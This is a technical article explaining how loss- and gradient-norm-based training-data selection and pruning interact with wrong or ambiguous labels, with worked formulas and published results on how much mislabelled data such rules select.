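# Selecting training data by loss or gradient norm when labels are wrong or ambiguous

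## Choosing training examples by loss or gradient norm

Selecting training data by loss or gradient norm is a way to train a neural network with less computation. A program scores examples by how badly the current model handles them, or by how strongly each one would change the model, and does the most computationally intensive part of training on the high scorers. Researchers have applied the idea to deep networks since about 2015, first to image classifiers and later to language models. Its well-known weakness is that an example with a wrong label also gets a high score, so wrong labels can make up a larger share of the selected examples than of the dataset, an effect called amplification.

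### Loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For one photograph, it might return 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for all other classes combined. Each training example pairs an input with a recorded label, the class that a person or program assigned to it. The example's cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If the photograph's recorded label is "cat", the loss is −ln 0.90, about 0.11. If it is "dog", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. The loss is calculated the same way whether or not the recorded label is correct.

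Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss over the dataset. An example's gradient lists how fast its loss would change with a slight change in each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the average. The learning rate scales the step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The gradient norm is the length of an example's gradient as a vector, and it measures how large an update that example would cause on its own, before scaling by the learning rate.

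Computing the loss takes a forward pass, in which the network turns the input into probabilities. Computing the gradient also takes a backward pass, which Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, estimate needs about twice as much computation as the forward pass on general-purpose hardware. Most selection methods meant to save computation therefore try to skip backward passes.

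### Why anyone would favour hard examples

Examples that a model has already learnt contribute almost nothing to the update. With two classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's raw output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label. This is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, about a hundred times larger. The ratio is only a guide, because the full gradient norm also depends on how strongly the parameters influence the output for that input (Choi, 2026, *LACS*). The difference still explains why *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2018) opens with the complaint that, after a few epochs, most of the computation goes to examples the network already gets right.

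Jiang and colleagues tested how well the gradient is preserved when training drops the easy examples. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. When they kept only the tenth of the data with the highest losses, over 80% of the gradient's entries had the same sign as in the full batch. After the first epoch, gradients from high-loss subsets were also closer in direction to the full-batch gradient than gradients from random subsets were.

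There is a more formal argument, and it concerns variance. Suppose the dataset has N examples and example i has gradient g_i. Draw example i with probability p_i, and multiply its gradient by 1/(N·p_i). On average the result equals the average gradient of the whole dataset, whatever the probabilities, provided none of them is zero. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Single draws still scatter around the average, and the scatter, summed over all parameters, is

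variance = (1/N²) · Σ ‖g_i‖² / p_i − ‖average gradient‖²

where ‖g_i‖ is the gradient norm. Alain, Lamb and colleagues (2015), in *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling*, proved that this is smallest when p_i is proportional to ‖g_i‖. Zhao and Zhang (2014), in *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling*, had already given essentially the same rule.

If nine examples have gradient norm 0.1 and one has norm 2, the norms add up to 2.9, so the optimal sampler draws the hard example 69% of the time and each easy one about 3.4% of the time. After the correction, the hard example's gradient norm shrinks from 2 to 0.29 and an easy example's grows from 0.1 to 0.29, so every update has the same length and only the direction varies. The average squared length falls from 0.409 under uniform sampling to 0.084, and the term that the formula subtracts is the same in both cases.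 If all ten norms were equal, the optimal sampler would do no better than uniform sampling.

Katharopoulos and Fleuret show why lower variance in the gradient estimate should speed up training. They write out how much closer one step brings the parameters to their best values, on average. With unbiased sampling, the sampling probabilities affect this quantity only through a penalty equal to the squared learning rate times the variance.

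The theorem shows how to estimate the average gradient over the recorded labels with as little variance as possible, whether or not those labels are correct. Treating that average as worth estimating requires a separate assumption, which Kutsuna (2025) makes explicit in *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training*, that the training pairs are independent draws from the distribution the model should learn. If some labels are wrong, the sampler gives a precise estimate of a contaminated average, which Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) call the wrong target in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*. A smaller gap between theory and practice is that the proof assumes independent draws with replacement, whereas ordinary training shuffles the dataset and goes through it once per epoch.

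Exact gradient norms also take too much computation to use directly, since they change with every update and computing them requires the backward passes one hoped to avoid. Alain and colleagues computed them on separate machines, which sent back one slightly outdated number per example. Katharopoulos and Fleuret derived an upper bound on the norm that needs only a forward pass, because most of the variation between examples comes from the last layer. The substitute that takes the least computation is the loss itself. In an earlier paper, *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017), Katharopoulos and Fleuret defended using the loss on the grounds that common losses rank examples in the same order as their gradient norms. But a year later they described it as not a particularly good approximation.

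### Online batch selection

Online batch selection means choosing which examples to train on at every training step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2015) introduced it in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, with a method that ranked the whole dataset by each example's most recently computed loss. The chance of selection fell exponentially with rank, and in one setting the highest-loss example was 100 times as likely to enter a batch as the lowest-loss one. They reported a speed-up of about five times on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but it lasted only about ten epochs unless they periodically recomputed the stored losses, which go out of date as the model changes.

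Most later methods don't store past losses. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that starts each step with a large random batch, say 320 examples. A forward pass on all 320 gives each a selection score, which is any number that determines whether or how often to train on an example. The 32 examples with the highest scores form the small batch, and only they are used for the backward pass and update. The next large batch comes from the examples not yet drawn in that epoch. In 2026, researchers fine-tuning language models still describe their work as part of this line of research, as in the survey of earlier methods in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026).

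This procedure reduces the number of update steps, but not necessarily the total computation. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes at most a third of the computation of a full training step, so scoring 320 examples to train on 32 takes up to about 3.3 times as much computation as the training itself. The procedure saves elapsed time if spare machines do the scoring in parallel. Someone with a single machine has to keep a much larger fraction of the examples they score.

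### Selective-Backprop

Selective-Backprop, the method of Jiang and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to make selection pay on one machine. It works as follows.

1. Shuffle the dataset and run a forward pass on the next batch to get each example's current loss.
2. Find the percentile of that loss among the last R losses, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
3. Raise the fraction to a power β and keep the example with that probability.
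4. Put the kept examples aside until they fill a batch, then run the backward pass on that batch and update the model.

With β = 2, an example at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance of selection, a median example 25%, and one at the 10th percentile 1%. Since percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method keeps roughly 1/(β + 1) of the data, or half at β = 1, a third at β = 2, and a quarter at β = 3. Because the rule depends only on rank, it keeps the same fraction late in training, when nearly every loss is tiny, and still favours the examples that are hardest at that moment.

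The Selective-Backprop paper measured how long training took to get within a given margin of ordinary training's final error. On CIFAR-10, where that final error was 2.96%, Selective-Backprop was 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as ordinary training at reaching 1.1 to 1.4 times that error. The speed-up was 3.4 to 3.5 times on SVHN, which has about 604,000 training images of house-number digits, and about 1.2 times on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and fewer examples of each. A variant that recomputed the selection losses only every third epoch was up to 5 times as fast on SVHN. The paper attributes the differences between datasets to redundancy, since a dataset with many easy, repetitive examples has more to skip. With a very large time budget, ordinary training reached a lower final error in these experiments.

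These numbers are mainly of historical interest. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) gave several methods the same fixed time budget to train BERT, a language model, from scratch. After 6 hours, the Selective-Backprop model averaged 75.3 on the GLUE language tests, against 77.1 for ordinary training. After 24 hours, the averages were 77.9 and 78.3. Selective-Backprop did no better when they left the time spent on selection out of the budget. They attribute the earlier gains to the learning-rate schedule. Training usually lowers the learning rate gradually and reaches its best result only at the end, so a comparison that stops the ordinary run partway through its schedule makes the faster method look better than it is. They list the Selective-Backprop paper among those with this problem.

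A more recent re-run on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. Choi got 89.55% accuracy with Selective-Backprop and 89.82% with full training, and Selective-Backprop used 28% fewer backward passes (1.795 million against 2.496 million). But selection needed 2.446 million extra forward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, skipping examples saved the equivalent of about 2.1 million forward passes, so the whole run used slightly more compute than full training. Reusing the selection pass for training, or scoring on cheaper hardware, would change this comparison.

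### Three rules a score can drive

Three quite different rules can use the same score, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. The ten examples from the variance calculation, nine easy and one hard, show how much the rules differ.

Top-k selection trains only on the k highest-scoring examples in a random batch and does not correct for the selection. With k = 1, the highest-scoring example supplies the entire update. Kawaguchi and Lu (2019) proved in *Ordered SGD* that, with loss as the score, this rule minimises a weighted average that gives more weight to examples ranked higher by loss, rather than the ordinary average loss. If the batch is the whole dataset and k = 1, training minimises the single largest loss. They regard the bias as a benefit because it makes training focus on small groups of unusual examples that have little influence on the ordinary average, but they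 add that such groups are informative only when they are not outliers or a by-product of noise.

Sampling without correcting weights draws examples with probabilities that rise with the score, then treats the drawn examples equally. In the ten-example case, with probabilities proportional to the score, the hard example takes 69% of the draws and so has 69% of the weight in the average update. Selective-Backprop works this way. So does the "importance sampling" baseline in the Selective-Backprop paper, because Jiang and colleagues ran Katharopoulos and Fleuret's method with the loss as its score and without the correcting weights. Jiang and colleagues' claim that Selective-Backprop is up to 1.8 times faster than importance sampling refers to that version.

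Weighted importance sampling also draws the hard example 69% of the time, but it divides each gradient by its sampling probability, so the hard example's weight in the average update returns to one tenth, as under uniform sampling. The variance theorem applies only to this one of the three rules. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's implementation scores a large random batch of B examples, draws a smaller batch of b from it with replacement, and gives an example drawn with probability g the weight 1/(B·g). It uses uniform sampling until the estimated gain from importance sampling justifies the extra computation for scoring. When B is three times b, that gain must exceed the gain from doubling the batch size.

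Weighted importance sampling may draw a mislabelled example more often, but the weights keep its average effect on the update the same as under uniform sampling. Top-k selection and uncorrected sampling increase that effect.

### Online selection and pruning

Pruning ranks the dataset by score once, often using a few briefly trained models, and discards part of it before the main training run. The terms "pruning" and "online batch selection" overlap. *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025) treats online batch selection as a special, more flexible kind of data pruning, and methods that repeatedly choose which examples to drop during training are often called "dynamic pruning".

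An online method can reverse its decisions because it rescores every example, usually once per epoch, and a skipped example can return if its loss goes up. Jiang and colleagues found that this matters, since the loss on an example tends to rise again when training ignores it for several epochs. Pruning removes examples permanently, and a mislabelled example that survives it stays for the whole run. However, pruning takes less compute because it scores examples only once and makes every later epoch shorter.

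### What makes an example hard

A high loss can mean that the model has not learnt an example yet, that the input is rare, or that there is a problem with the label. All these methods are meant to select the first kind of example. Different kinds of label problems behave differently.

*Random label noise* replaces a label with another class regardless of what the input looks like. For example, someone sorting photographs might click the wrong folder and file a picture of a dog under "lorries". *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes the usual simulation, in which each label is kept with probability 1 − ξ and otherwise changed to one of the other classes, all equally likely. Papers also call this symmetric or uniform noise.

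*Class confusion* is the systematic mislabelling of one class as another that looks like it. A mushroom picker who has never learnt to tell two similar species apart will keep writing the same wrong name. The standard model is a table giving the probability of each recorded class for each true class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the typical example of cats being mislabelled as dogs more often than as aeroplanes. Class confusion is also called asymmetric, pair or class-conditional noise.

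An *ambiguous input* is one for which more than one label is reasonable. A hastily written digit may be a 1 or a 7, and two careful readers can disagree without either making a mistake. Many papers count such inputs as noise together with wrong labels. Mindermann and colleagues, for example, call a web-scraped example noisy if its label is incorrect or inherently ambiguous. A related term, *instance-dependent noise*, refers to errors whose probability varies with the input, as when annotators mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones. This term still assumes a true label that the annotator missed, whereas the ambiguous digit may have no true label that further checking could find.

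## What wrong and ambiguous labels do to the scores

Loss, gradient norm and EL2N (a third score, described below) all compare the model's predicted probabilities with the recorded label. How high they are for a wrong or ambiguous label depends on what the model predicts for the input, which changes during training.

### From the loss to the gradient

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If y is the recorded class, the loss is

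loss = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

To get the gradient at the output layer, differentiate this with respect to each logit z_k. The logarithm contributes exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just p_k. The term −z_y contributes −1 if k is the recorded class and 0 otherwise. So

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

where t_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for all others. The gradient at the output layer is the predicted probabilities minus the recorded label, and EL2N is the length of this vector:

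EL2N = √( Σ_k (p_k − t_k)² )

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced the EL2N score for pruning training data. The paper averaged the score over ten networks, each trained for a few epochs from a different random start.

By the chain rule, an example's full gradient is the sum over classes of (p_k − t_k) times the gradient of logit k with respect to the parameters. For the last layer's weights, the gradient norm is EL2N times the length of the activation vector entering the layer. An example with EL2N 0.74 and activations of length 20 therefore has a larger last-layer gradient (14.8) than one with EL2N 1.36 and activations of length 10 (13.6). Paul and colleagues show that EL2N approximates the full gradient norm, up to a constant, when the logit gradients are roughly at right angles to one another and similar in length across classes and examples. They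 found that the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs.

The loss has no upper limit. It is 6.9 when the model gives the recorded label a probability of one in a thousand, and 13.8 at one in a million. EL2N cannot exceed √2, about 1.41, which it reaches when the model puts all its probability on a single wrong class. With two classes, as Horváth and colleagues show, EL2N equals √2·(1 − e^(−loss)), so the two scores rank examples in the same order. With more classes the order can differ, because EL2N also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. For an example labelled as the first class, a prediction of (0.45, 0.55, 0) has a loss of 0.80 and an EL2N of 0.78, while (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) has a higher loss, 0.92, but a lower EL2N, 0.73.

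### The scores on four examples

Take a classifier with three classes, and a single model rather than an average over several.

| Example | Predicted probabilities | Recorded class | Loss | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 | first | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Same input, wrong label | 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 | second | 3.69 | 1.36 |
| Hard, correct label | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | first | 0.92 | 0.74 |
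| Evenly ambiguous between two classes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | first | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In the second row, for instance, the error vector is (0.95, −0.975, 0.025), and its length is √(0.9025 + 0.9506 + 0.0006) = 1.36.

The mislabeled example scores highest on both loss and EL2N, so top-k selection with k = 1 would pick it with either score. Sampling in proportion to the score, however, draws it 4.0 times as often as the hard, correctly labeled example if the score is the loss, and 1.8 times as often if it is EL2N.

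Horváth and colleagues found a similar pattern with real human mistakes. They used CIFAR-10N, for which three people relabelled each CIFAR-10 training photograph, and counted the 9% of photographs whose majority vote differed from the original label as wrongly labelled. They scored every photograph with three proxy models, small networks trained only for scoring. The usual measure of how well a score picks out wrong labels is the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrongly labelled example above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. The AUROC was 0.918 for the average loss and 0.921 for EL2N, so the two ranked the photographs almost equally well. But wrongly labelled photographs had, on average, 4.1 times the dataset's mean loss and only 2.9 times its mean EL2N.

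Averaging the loss over several models makes wrong labels stand out more. In the same test, the loss of one proxy detected wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.823, and the mean loss of three proxies reached 0.918. A correct example near the boundary between two classes may be hard for one network and easy for the next, but a photograph of a dog labelled "lorry" is hard for all of them. This is a problem for anyone who averages to estimate more reliably which examples are worth training on, because averaging also ranks wrongly labelled examples higher.

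A wrong label raises the scores of a hard input much less than those of an easy one. Labelling the hard input in the table as the second class instead of the first raises its loss from 0.92 to 1.05 and its EL2N from 0.74 to 0.80. The same mistake on the easy input raises the loss from 0.05 to 3.69. Mistakes on typical, easily recognised inputs therefore get the highest scores.

Freese and Theunissen (2026) report results in *Data Pruning* that fit this arithmetic. They ranked examples by EL2N before and after replacing 30% of the labels at random in a synthetic dataset, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using scores taken after 20 epochs and averaged over ten models. Examples with corrupted labels moved strongly towards the hardest end, except that those already among the hardest tended to rank as somewhat easier after corruption. Examples whose labels were unchanged tended to keep their relative positions.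 These tendencies were clearer on some of the datasets than on others. The comparison does not cover class confusion, because all the errors were random replacements.

### Irreducible loss

Suppose a large number of careful annotators labelled the same input, and a fraction q_k of them chose class k. The average loss of a prediction p over their labels is

−Σ_k q_k ln p_k = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k + Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k)

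The first sum on the right is the entropy of the label given the input, which does not depend on the model. The second sum is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Learning can shrink only the second sum, so the entropy is the lowest the expected loss can be. It equals the irreducible loss averaged over the labels an annotator might record. For one example whose recorded label is y, the irreducible loss is −ln q_y.

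If annotators split evenly between two classes, the floor is ln 2, or 0.69, which is the loss in the last row of the table. If they split 70 to 30, it is 0.61.

Label errors produce a floor in the same way, even when every input has one clear true class. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give the entropy for random label noise. With N classes and a share ρ of the labels wrong, it is

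−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) + ρ ln(N − 1)

With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes, the lowest expected cross-entropy loss is 1.55. A model that reached it would give the true class a probability of 0.60 and each of the other nine 0.044. Its loss would be 0.51 on every correct label and 3.11 on every wrong one, so improving the model to this point would not remove the gap between them.

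Class confusion with the same error rate gives wrong labels a lower loss. If all the wrong labels of a class go to one other class, the best possible model gives the true class a probability of 0.60 and the confused class 0.40. Correct labels again have a loss of 0.51, but wrong ones have a loss of only 0.92, the same as the hard, correctly labelled example in the table. An error rate of 40% is high only compared with carefully labelled data.

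The entropy also explains why high-scoring ambiguous examples can contribute so little to training. Averaged over the annotators' labels, the error vector is p − q, which is zero once the model predicts the right split. Each ambiguous example still has a nonzero error vector. If the model correctly predicts an even split between the first two classes, the error vector is (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for an example labelled as the first class and (0.5, −0.5, 0) for one labelled as the second. Both have EL2N 0.71, but their updates cancel. A selection method that favours such inputs keeps running backward passes on them for the rest of training, even though the updates no longer improve the model's predictions for them on average.

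No threshold on the score can fix this, because the score does not include q. In the third row of the table, the model predicts (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the recorded label is the first class. Every annotator may choose the first class, and the model may not have learnt the input yet, so further training could remove all of the 0.92 loss. Alternatively, 40% of annotators may choose the first class, 35% the second and 25% the third, so the prediction is already perfect. The input, prediction and recorded label are identical in both cases, so the loss, EL2N and full gradient norm are too. Distinguishing the cases requires further information, such as another label, a model trained on other data, or the history of the score.

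Even with more information, methods often separate mislabelled examples from ambiguous ones only roughly. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* that both mislabelled examples and correctly labelled but ambiguous ones can have high EL2N. Their method adds two measures of where an image lies relative to others in the network's internal representation. They tested it on ImageNet-100, about 130,000 photographs in 100 classes, after changing 5% of the labels at random. A version using a ResNet50 network found over 99% of the changed labels, but only 20% of the photographs it flagged had a changed label. It also flagged roughly a fifth of the untouched photographs. Some of those may have been mislabelled in the original dataset, but it seems unlikely that all were.

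### Early learning and late memorisation

Training on other data cannot remove an example's irreducible loss. But a large enough network trained on the example itself can memorise its recorded label, whatever that label is, and its loss on the example then falls towards zero. What we can learn from a score therefore depends on when memorisation happens.

At the start of training, no score is useful for judging labels. An untrained ten-class network that gives every class a probability of about 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 and an EL2N of 0.95 on every example, whether its label is right or wrong. As the network learns patterns that many examples share, such as what dogs generally look like, its loss falls on correct labels and rises on labels that contradict those patterns. Later it memorises the contradicting labels individually, and their losses fall too.

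Baygorrea and Gomes followed this process epoch by epoch on MNIST. They moved between 20% and 80% of the labels to random wrong classes, then trained a small network (two hidden layers, about 670,000 parameters) for 200 epochs, with ten runs at each error rate. After five epochs the network still predicted the true class for 96% of the wrongly labelled digits at the 20% error rate, and for 83% at the 80% rate. It predicted the wrong recorded label for at most 3% of them. When a network predicts another class, the recorded label has a probability below one half and so a loss above 0.69, which means almost all the wrong labels had substantial losses at this point.

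The network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by around epochs 10 to 12, half by epochs 18 to 23, and nine tenths by epochs 44 to 72. By epoch 200 it predicted the recorded label for 96% to 98% of them, so scoring the data then would give low losses for nearly all the wrong labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled test digits peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and at the 40% error rate it fell from 96.5% to 65.9% by the end of training.

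Examples mislabelled through class confusion start to score like correctly labelled ones almost immediately. In another set of runs, Baygorrea and Gomes moved 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit up. After one epoch, the network predicted the wrong label it had been given for 21% of the relabelled images. It was mostly learning the confusion as a pattern shared by many examples, rather than memorising individual images. Baygorrea and Gomes calculate that 19% would match even if the predictions did not depend on which individual images had wrong labels.

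Evidence from larger networks is similar, although the timing differs. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes two stages of training under label noise, in a theoretical analysis of a small convolutional network and in an experiment with a VGG network on two CIFAR-10 classes. Horváth and colleagues trained a VGG network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes for 160 epochs and found that it fitted wrong labels late, as the learning rate came down. When they mislabelled a quarter of the examples, the final network predicted 56% of the wrong labels if the errors were random and 94% if the errors were on the examples with the largest gradient norms. So an epoch that works for scoring on one dataset may be too late on another, and the epoch numbers from MNIST should not be used elsewhere.

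Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo 113, in which sums wrap round to 0 after 112, and replaced a share of the answers with random wrong ones. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones, across several optimisers and network sizes. They report the same order on MNIST with a three-layer network, so the arithmetic task alone does not explain it. In both cases they used the whole training set for every update, and they suggest that wrong labels then get a larger optimisation signal per example. Most selection methods train on small batches, where there is more evidence that correct labels are fitted first.

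Scores taken at the epoch with the best test accuracy can be poor at showing which labels are wrong. That epoch would have worked on MNIST, but *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports experiments in which it would fail. They used photographs of cats and dogs, with 5,600 correct labels and 1,400 random ones. At the two larger network sizes tested, the deeper networks reached their lowest average test error only after they had fitted all the random labels, so scores from that point in training would be among the worst for finding wrong labels.

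Some methods average the score over the whole run instead of choosing an epoch. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists this as an alternative to using the score at the last epoch. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 4 for 20 epochs and 0.05 for the remaining 180, while an easy correct example has a loss of 0.05 throughout. Their losses are equal at the last epoch, but their averages are 0.45 and 0.05. Averaging can still confuse wrong labels with correct examples that are learned slowly. A correct example with a loss of 0.9 for the first 100 epochs and 0.05 for the last 100 averages 0.48, so it ranks above the wrong label.

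## Estimating how many wrong labels a rule will select

Wrong labels tend to score high while a model is still learning, but how many of them a rule selects depends on the rule as well as on the scores. Horváth and colleagues show how to calculate the number before the main training run:

1. Train a few small proxy models briefly on the dataset as it is, wrong labels included, and score every example with them. On CIFAR-10, training three proxies for 20 epochs takes about 2% of the computation of the main run.
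2. Work out, at least approximately, which labels are wrong. People can check a random sample by hand, or the label-free check described below can stand in for them.
3. For a sampler, divide the mean score of the wrongly labelled examples by the mean score of the whole dataset. For pruning or top-k selection, calculate the AUROC.
4. Put the result and the error rate into the matching formula.

If the rule uses the proxies' own scores, as pruning often does, the estimate is as reliable as step 2. Online batch selection uses the current losses of the model being trained, and the proxies' losses at a similar stage of training are only a rough guide to those.

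### What the analysis assumes

We assume that a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, with ε below one half. The errors may fall on any examples for any reason, and an adversary may even choose them, as long as nobody changes them after seeing the proxies. Statisticians call this ε-contamination. It covers random label noise and class confusion but not ambiguous inputs, because the formulas apply only when every label is either right or wrong.

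Horváth and colleagues call label errors *loss-aligned* if the loss of a briefly trained proxy detects them with an AUROC of at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The errors in the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N meet this definition. So do the errors in its "worst" labels, which use a wrong annotation whenever any of the three annotators made a mistake. Of these labels, 40% are wrong, and the loss of a single proxy detects the errors with an AUROC of 0.85.

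### Samplers

A sampler with scores s_i and mean score s̄ draws example i with probability

q_i = (s_i + ξ·s̄) / ((1 + ξ)·N·s̄)

The smoothing constant ξ adds a little of the average score to every example, so that none has a probability of zero. Let x be the mean score of the wrongly labelled examples divided by s̄. There are εN such examples, so their scores add up to εN·x·s̄. Adding up their probabilities gives

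share of visits to wrong labels = ε · (x + ξ) / (1 + ξ)

Only the mean score of the wrong labels matters, so a few enormous scores have the same effect as uniformly moderate ones with the same mean. In one CIFAR-10 test with 25% wrong labels, the loss of a single proxy gave x = 2.86. With ξ = 0.1, the sampler multiplies the share of wrong labels by 2.96/1.1 = 2.69, so they make up 67% of visits. More smoothing moves the share back towards 25%, but even ξ = 1 gives 48%. Whatever the smoothing, the share is below the error rate only if x is below 1, meaning that wrong labels score lower on average than correct ones.

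The same formula works for human errors. The majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N have a 9% error rate. With ξ = 0.1, the formula gives wrong labels 34% of visits under the mean loss, which has a ratio of 4.1, and 24% under EL2N, which has a ratio of 2.9.

The formula also covers Selective-Backprop, with the loss percentile raised to the power β as the score and no smoothing. In the worst case, every wrong label has a higher loss than every correct one, and wrong labels make up 1 − (1 − ε)^(β+1) of the selected examples. At a 10% error rate, that is 19% for β = 1, 27% for β = 2 and 34% for β = 3.

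The formula counts visits. With the correcting weights of importance sampling, wrong labels still have only 25% of the weight in the average update.

The 67% is a calculation, because none of the samplers that Horváth and colleagues ran used the plain loss. They ran a sampler based on gradient norms after mislabelling the examples with the largest gradient norms under a separate model, which is close to the worst case for such a sampler. At a 10% error rate, 72% of its visits went to wrong labels, and at 25%, 83% did. They also ran five samplers that scored each example by how much its loss rank varied between proxies. For these, the formula's predictions for visits relative to uniform sampling matched the observed ratios to within 0.005. Because the formula is an identity, this match mainly confirms that the code drew examples as intended.

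### Pruning and top-k selection

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and every wrong label has a higher loss than every correct one, which is an AUROC of 1. A rule that keeps the quarter of examples with the highest loss then keeps all the wrong labels, and they make up 40% of the kept examples. With the same perfect ranking, if a fraction ε of all labels is wrong and the rule keeps a fraction α of the examples, the wrong share of the kept examples is ε/α. If α is smaller than ε, every kept label is wrong.

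Real scores rank examples less cleanly, so the AUROC only limits the share of wrong labels in the kept set to a range. Suppose 10 of 100 examples are wrongly labelled and the rule keeps the 25 with the highest scores. Pairing each wrong label with each correct one gives 10 × 90 = 900 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction of these in which the wrong label scores higher. If the rule keeps 4 wrong labels and 21 correct ones, each of those 21 outscores each of the 6 wrong labels left out. At least 21 × 6 = 126 pairs, or 14%, are then in the wrong order, so the AUROC cannot be above 0.86. Keeping fewer wrong labels would put even more pairs in the wrong order, so if the AUROC is above 0.86, the rule must have kept more than 4.

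A random quarter has 2.5 wrong labels on average. The same count gives 22.5 × 7.5 = 168.75 pairs in the wrong order, or 18.75%, so any score with an AUROC of at least 0.8125 keeps at least as many wrong labels as random selection would. With other numbers the fraction is always α(1 − α), because the error rate cancels out. The general rule is that a subset is no cleaner than a random one if

AUROC ≥ 1 − α(1 − α)

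The AUROC threshold is 0.75 for keeping half the data, 0.8125 for a quarter and 0.91 for a tenth. It is lowest at one half, and the definition of loss-aligned errors uses that minimum. An AUROC of 0.75 therefore guarantees the bad outcome only when half the data is kept. The argument requires only a ranked list, so it also applies to top-k selection within a batch, using that batch's own error rate and AUROC. For example, the threshold for choosing 32 examples from 320 is 0.91.

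Counting the pairs that must be in the right order, those between a wrong label kept and a correct label left out, gives an upper limit. With A for the AUROC and c for the wrong labels kept as a share of the whole dataset, the limits are

c ≥ ½ · [α + ε − √((α − ε)² + 4(1 − A)·ε(1 − ε))]

c ≤ ½ · [√((1 − ε − α)² + 4A·ε(1 − ε)) − (1 − ε − α)]

and c cannot exceed α or ε. Dividing c by α gives the share of wrong labels in the subset. Some ordering of the examples reaches each limit, so the AUROC alone cannot give a narrower range.

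If the AUROC is at most α(1 − α), the subset is at least as clean as a random one. Between the two thresholds, it may be cleaner or less clean. For example, with 10% wrong labels, a quarter of the data kept and an AUROC of 0.80, just under the upper threshold, anywhere from 9% to 39% of the subset's labels could be wrong, compared with about 10% in a random subset.

### Predicted and observed shares

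The main test used CIFAR-10 with 25% of the labels changed, again those of the examples with the largest gradient norms. Three proxies with different small architectures scored the data after 20 epochs. The mean rank in the table is an example's position in the list sorted by loss, averaged over the three proxies. The last column comes from the visit formula with ξ = 0.1.

| Score | AUROC | Wrong labels in the top quarter, predicted | Observed | Ratio x | Predicted share of visits |
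|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, one proxy | 0.929 | 54–95% | 77% | 2.86 | 67% |
| Mean loss, three proxies | 0.976 | 73–98% | 87% | 2.81 | 66% |
| Mean rank, three proxies | 0.977 | 74–98% | 87% | 1.68 | 40% |

All three scores are far above the threshold of 0.8125. In a randomly chosen quarter of the data, 25% of the labels would be wrong. The guarantee holds for keep fractions between 8% and 92% with the single proxy, and between 3% and 97% with the two averages.

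Mean rank is as bad as mean loss for pruning, but a sampler that uses it oversamples wrong labels much less. Ranks are evenly spaced, so no example can score more than about twice the average, and a quarter of the data can have a ratio of at most 1.75. Losses have no such limit. The ratio is therefore the relevant measure when choosing a score for sampling, and AUROC is the relevant one for pruning. A good value of one is little evidence of a good value of the other.

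The ranges also held for human errors. Horváth and colleagues measured the AUROC of EL2N on CIFAR-10N and recorded their predictions before training any main model. For the majority-vote labels, where the AUROC was 0.921, they predicted that 23% to 36% of the top quarter would be wrong, and 31% was. For the "worst" labels, they predicted 68% to 100%, and the observed share was 92%.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* offers a rough check on other datasets. It flagged as many high-loss examples as there were wrong labels and counted the wrong labels it missed. The share it caught equals the share of wrong labels in a top-loss subset with α = ε. With the loss from the last epoch, the subset was 91% wrong on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise, and 87% wrong when the errors in each class all went to one other class. On CIFAR-100 the shares were 87% and 51%. They were 66% on the majority-vote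 labels of CIFAR-10N, 68% on Clothing1M (clothing photographs, 38% wrong) and 56% on Food-101N (food photographs with labels from the web, 19% wrong). Across the image datasets, the share of wrong labels was 1.8 to 7.3 times as high in the subset as in the full dataset.

### Estimating the inputs without knowing which labels are wrong

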